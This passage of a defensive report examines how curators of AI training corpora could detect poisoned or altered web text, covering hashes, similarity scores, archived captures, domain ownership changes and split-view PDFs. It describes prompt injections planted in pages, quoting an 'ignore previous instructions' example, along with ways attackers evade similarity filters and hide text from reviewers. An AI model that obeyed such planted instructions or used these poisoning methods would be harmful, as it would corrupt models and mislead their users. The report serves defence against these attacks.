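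Hashes work for a list of links if the links point to stored captures. Each entry could give the URL, the time of the capture and the hash of the stored page, and every client would get the same file. If the links point to the live web, as they did for the people who rebuilt WebText, most legitimate pages would fail the check.

### Why honest pages fail a hash check

Many servers rebuild a page for each visit. They may insert a different advertisement, today's date or a script with a new random number, and any of these changes the hash of the HTML even if the article is the same. The hash also changes when site owners edit their pages.

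In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues measured how much the text of cited web pages changes. They took links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. For each link, they looked for one archived copy from before the article's publication and one from after it, and kept the link only if both copies had the same text. The matching text showed what the page contained when the article came out. In August 2015, they compared that text with the live page.

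Of 313,591 links, 21% no longer returned a page. The researchers could compare the text of 241,091 of the others, and 76% had changed. A client that rebuilt a corpus from these links and accepted only unchanged text would have kept about 18% of the pages. For comparison, a third of the CC-3M images still matched their hashes after five years.

A check on the HTML would probably have rejected even more pages. The study left out pages that changed around the time of publication, so the remaining ones were more stable than usual. It also ignored code changes that don't affect the text.

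Many of the changes were small. Three years later, 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 still scored above 80 out of 100 on an average of four similarity measures. But some pages changed completely without any sign of an attack. For example, the home page of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory got new content and a new design within about three months in 2009.

Even archived pages, which should stay the same, can produce a different hash when reopened. Web archives usually don't let visitors download the stored files, but rebuild each page in the browser with replay software. Aturban, Klein and colleagues opened 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 14 months (*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, 2023). Each time, they hashed the page together with its images, scripts and other files. They got more than one hash for 88% of the pages, and a new hash every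 time for 16%.

The causes were mostly harmless. One archived government page had a script that picked one of three banner pictures at random. A spam filter used by one archive disguised email addresses differently on each visit. Archives also filled gaps with copies of images from other dates, and those copies could change as the collection grew.

These figures make text look less stable than it is. A text corpus needs only the HTML, but the average page came with 42 other files, and a change in any of them altered the hash. Aturban and colleagues also note that ordinary hashes work on the stored WARC files, which Common Crawl, unlike most archives, lets anyone download. A client should therefore hash the stored file rather than the page a browser displays. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) recommends keeping the hashes in independent archives.

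Common Crawl estimates that the share of page hashes two of its monthly crawls have in common is about as small as the estimate's error of 1%. These hashes cover the raw HTML, according to a post in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list. The overlap doesn't measure how many pages changed, because each crawl also visits many different URLs. But a curator who kept only pages with a hash from the previous crawl would have almost nothing left.

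### Comparing the text instead of the file

A curator can avoid some false alarms by hashing only the extracted text. This ignores scripts and page design, but a corrected typo or a new date in the text still changes the hash.

The next option is to accept text that is similar enough to an earlier capture. Curators already use two such methods to find near-duplicates. Both can start by splitting a page into all its runs of, say, five consecutive words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two versions, their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs in either version:

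J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*MinHash* estimates J without comparing the full sets. It applies many hash functions to every run and keeps the smallest result from each. For any one function, the probability that two versions have the same smallest result is J, so the share of functions whose smallest results match estimates J.

*SimHash* turns each run into a number, for example one with 64 bits. The page's fingerprint records whether most runs have a 1 or a 0 at each position. Similar pages get fingerprints that differ in only a few bits, while those of unrelated pages differ in about half.

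Suppose the walking club's page about a coastal walk has 500 words, and one sentence warns that the causeway is unsafe at high tide. The page has 496 runs of five words, which are all different. An attacker changes "unsafe" to "safe". Only five runs contain that word, so the two versions share 491 runs and have 501 different runs between them:

J = 491 / 501 ≈ 0.98

With 128 hash functions, about 125 MinHash results would match. The table compares this edit with other changes to the same page. The SimHash column gives the approximate average number of bits that would differ.

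| Change to the page | Shared runs | Different runs in total | Jaccard similarity | SimHash bits that differ, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes "unsafe" to "safe" | 491 | 501 | 0.98 | 3 |
| The attacker adds a 37-word comment at the end | 496 | 533 | 0.93 | 5 |
| The club adds 100 words of news at the end | 496 | 596 | 0.83 | 9 |
| A new owner replaces all 500 words | 0 | 992 | 0 | 32 |

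Any threshold that accepts the club's news also accepts both attacks. A stricter threshold of 0.95 would reject the news and still accept the most dangerous edit. These scores measure how much the text has changed, not what the change means, so an attacker can get past them without the forgery that a perceptual hash would require.

Jones and colleagues calculated Jaccard similarity from the letters in a text, ignoring their order, so "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" count as identical. "Birds eat cake" scores 91 out of 100 because it adds only the letter k. SimHash was more sensitive to these changes, with scores of 67 and 73. Comparing five-word runs would catch the change in word order, but a small edit to a long page would still register as a small change, whatever unit is compared.

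Similarity scores are more useful for finding pages that a new owner has replaced completely. They can also help when a curator combines several crawls and removes near-duplicates. If the curator keeps the oldest copy of each page, the original warning about the causeway survives instead of the altered version, and keeping the newest copy does the reverse. Keeping the oldest copy takes no extra work, but it also discards honest corrections, and it doesn't help if the attacker's page is the only copy in the collection.

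Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation of planted comments, and it made no difference to how many comments survived. But they took all their pages from a single crawl, so the filter had no earlier versions to compare them with.

### Tracing text through older captures

A curator can check what has changed on a page instead of calculating one score for the whole page. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing captures of the same page from different crawls and treating the page as riskier if new comments have appeared, but they haven't tested this. The same comparison would isolate the altered sentence about the causeway, which a person or a language model could then check without reading the rest of the page.

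Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, used older captures to find out how long *prompt injections* stay online. These are instructions that someone places in a web page for AI systems to follow. A typical one tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and write a story about a tiger. They are meant for AI systems that read the page, rather than for training data, but they show how long text written for machines can remain on a website.

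The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release for nearly 4,000 phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They then searched the Internet Archive for copies of these pages from three, six and twelve months earlier.

| Age of the archived copy | Pages with a copy | Copies that already contained an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
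| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

If a curator had accepted only text that had been online for a year, about two thirds of the pages that had a year-old copy would have passed. Age is therefore weak evidence that text is safe. It helps only if someone is likely to notice bad text and remove it, as Wikipedia's editors do. On most websites, nobody checks for text that visitors can't see.

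The figures probably don't apply directly to poisoned training data, for several reasons:

- The researchers started with injections that were still online in October 2025. Any that appeared and disappeared before then are missing, so long-lasting ones are overrepresented.
- The sites' own operators had added about 80% of the injections and had no reason to remove them. The same is true of an attacker who owns a domain, but not of a hacker or someone who posts a comment.
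- The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts, so a decision by one operator could affect hundreds of pages.
- About 45% of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself. Programs that extract text for a corpus ignore these.

When the researchers rechecked the injections in page HTML in January 2026, about a third were gone, for example because a job listing had closed. A curator who waited three months and kept only text that was still online would have excluded those injections, but would also have lost any honest text that had disappeared in the meantime.

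Older captures of a page are better evidence of when a passage appeared than of whether it is safe. If a sentence changed between a capture from 2022 and one from September 2023, and the domain's current registration began in May 2023, the curator has good reason to distrust the new version. Whoever bought the domain can't edit captures that an archive already holds. After someone discovers an attack, the dates also show which crawls to clean.

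Comparing a page with earlier captures works only if a crawler has visited it before. Common Crawl describes its crawls as partial samples of a changing population of URLs. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) models this population as a lasting core of well-linked URLs surrounded by pages that come and go. Curators will therefore find earlier captures more often for well-linked pages. If an attacker adds new pages to an old domain, those pages will have no earlier captures, though a domain that suddenly has many new pages and no old ones is itself suspicious.

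A comparison can also miss text that the crawler never received. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a website could send an injection only to certain AI systems while giving Common Crawl a clean page. This matters less for poisoning, because the attacker has to show the crawler the poisoned text.

### Resetting trust when a domain changes hands

Registration dates and the other ownership signals work the same way for text as for images. An image client must either keep or discard a changed file, but a text curator can keep the new owner's pages and treat them like pages from an unknown website.

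A curator who scores domains for quality or keeps an allowlist of trusted sites would judge a page captured at time t by counting good evidence about the domain only if it dates from after r(d), the start of its current registration. Captures of harbourwalks.example from before May 2023 would still benefit from the club's ten good years. Captures from September 2023 would get no credit for those years, and the new owner would have to earn a good score.

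False alarms would do little harm. If the club let its registration lapse and then bought the name back, its new pages would lose their advantage for a while but could still enter the corpus through the normal filters. The curator can therefore act on weaker evidence of a sale than an image client that deletes files would need.

The reset should probably apply only to good marks. If a new registration also removed a domain from a blocklist, a spammer could let a blocked domain lapse and register it again to clear its record. But an honest buyer of a domain with a bad history would stay blocked until someone reviewed the site.

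No public corpus or AI laboratory seems to report resetting trust in this way. Laboratories publish little about how they select their data, so some may do it privately. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, but that concerns how text gets onto a page, not who owns the domain.

Resetting a domain's reputation would help only curators who trust some domains more than others. Apart from its blocklist, the Dolma 3 pipeline judges mainly the text, so a reset would barely affect someone who buys an old domain. To affect such a buyer, the curator would have to leave out all text from recently re-registered domains, at least for a few months. As with images, this would probably remove little good data. But an attacker could wait until the exclusion ends, and the study of prompt injections suggests that a delay doesn't remove much text that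 the site's owner wants to keep.

The reset also depends on the curator noticing the sale. If a registrar auctions the domain before deletion, the good score may pass to the buyer.

### Agreement between independent sources

Carlini and colleagues proposed trusting only content that appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. The NSA and its partners later suggested the same remedy for crawled data.

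The researchers don't work out the details. They compare the problem to reaching agreement in a blockchain, where one participant can pretend to be many, and say a solution would need to account for how training uses the data.

Counting websites isn't enough, because domains are cheap. If a client required 20 sites to agree, an attacker could register 20 domains for $200 to $240 at the prices in the 2023 survey. Legitimate sites also republish the same material, so 20 newspapers that print the same agency report are one source. To establish that the sites are independent, the client would have to check for different owners, hosting companies and registration dates, and the same gaps in the records as before would limit this check.

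A rule that trusted text because it appeared on many sites would have favoured the most common prompt injections. Khodayari and colleagues found one instruction for AI systems to return a fixed string forever on 1,018 hosts. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study, which included results from Common Crawl and two other search services.

Agreement is also harder to define for text than for an image and its caption. Many sites may give the height of a mountain, and a client could compare their figures, but a walking club may be the only source that describes its own coastal walk. A rule that required a second source would reject that page, along with most first-hand reports and original writing. Because duplicates are usually removed, the client would also have to count the copies before deleting them. Sources may not agree on matters of opinion, such as whether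 Boeing is better than Airbus.

Small languages would be affected most because they have few independent websites. A strict rule would remove much of their legitimate text, and an attacker would need only a few domains to outvote the rest.

The approach seems more practical for checking a limited set of facts that many sites report than for filtering a whole crawl. Repetition could also be a warning sign, because a backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues tested needs the same unusual phrase in about 250 documents. If a phrase appears hundreds of times but only on domains that changed hands recently, a curator would have reason to investigate it. No one seems to have tested either idea on a pretraining corpus.

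### Files that people and programs read differently

All these comparisons assume that the text a program extracts is the text a person would see. In a PDF, the two can differ while the file and its hash stay the same. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call such files *split-view PDFs*. Each file contains both versions from the start, so nobody has to replace it later, as they would in split-view poisoning.

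This is possible because a PDF stores the appearance of its text separately from the information that programs use to extract it. A font may draw the letter R for a certain code while another table maps that code to A. A reader then sees R, while a program that follows the table extracts A. The format allows this so that people can search and copy text in unusual fonts.

Liu and Ming found 25 such gaps between the displayed and extracted text and sorted them into four groups:

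| Type of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| The file declares a different meaning for visible text | The page shows "SAFE", and the program extracts "FRAUD" |
| The file contains invisible text | The program extracts a sentence that the page never displays |
| The file stores text in a different order | A reader sees A B C D E F across two columns, and the program extracts A C E B D F |
| The font information is incomplete or misleading | The page shows "ABC", and the program extracts "CAB" |

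The 25 gaps were tested on 16 PDF-processing tools and seven commercial AI services. Each gap worked on at least one tool, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 gaps. The results depended mainly on the software that converted the PDF into text, and less on the language model. The same model could receive different text from the same file depending on whether the file was sent through a website or a programming interface.

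The tests used user-uploaded documents, not pretraining corpora. But corpus builders who include PDFs also have to extract their text. The libraries that Liu and Ming describe as common in AI applications, such as pypdf and MuPDF, are general-purpose tools. An attacker who owned the walking club's domain could publish a PDF guide that looks harmless to every visitor but produces different text when extracted for the corpus. A reviewer who opened the archived file would also see nothing wrong. A hash of the extracted text wouldn't help if the curator and the client used the same software, because both would extract the attacker's version.

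Ordinary web pages can contain hidden text too. Of the 4,608 prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in HTML elements, only 236 were visible in a browser when they checked. At least 2,703 were hidden, for example in tiny letters or in letters the same colour as the background. A program that extracts text without checking how the page displays it may still include these hidden injections.

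Filters that search for hidden text catch only some split-view PDFs, because in the first, third and fourth groups all the text on the page may be visible. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that flagged all 25 gaps, but they designed its rules around the same gaps, so it could miss new ones.

A more general defence is to turn each page into an image and read the text from that. If the program relies entirely on the image, this avoids the gap between the text a person sees and the text the program extracts. One of the web services that Liu and Ming tested seemed to resist the attack with short PDFs but became vulnerable with longer ones, possibly because it switched to ordinary text extraction. Liu and Ming also suggest extracting the text both ways and comparing the results. The comparison would have to allow for recognition errors and legitimate differences, such as descriptions added for blind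 readers. If it tolerated small differences in wording, it could miss a change from "unsafe" to "safe" here too.
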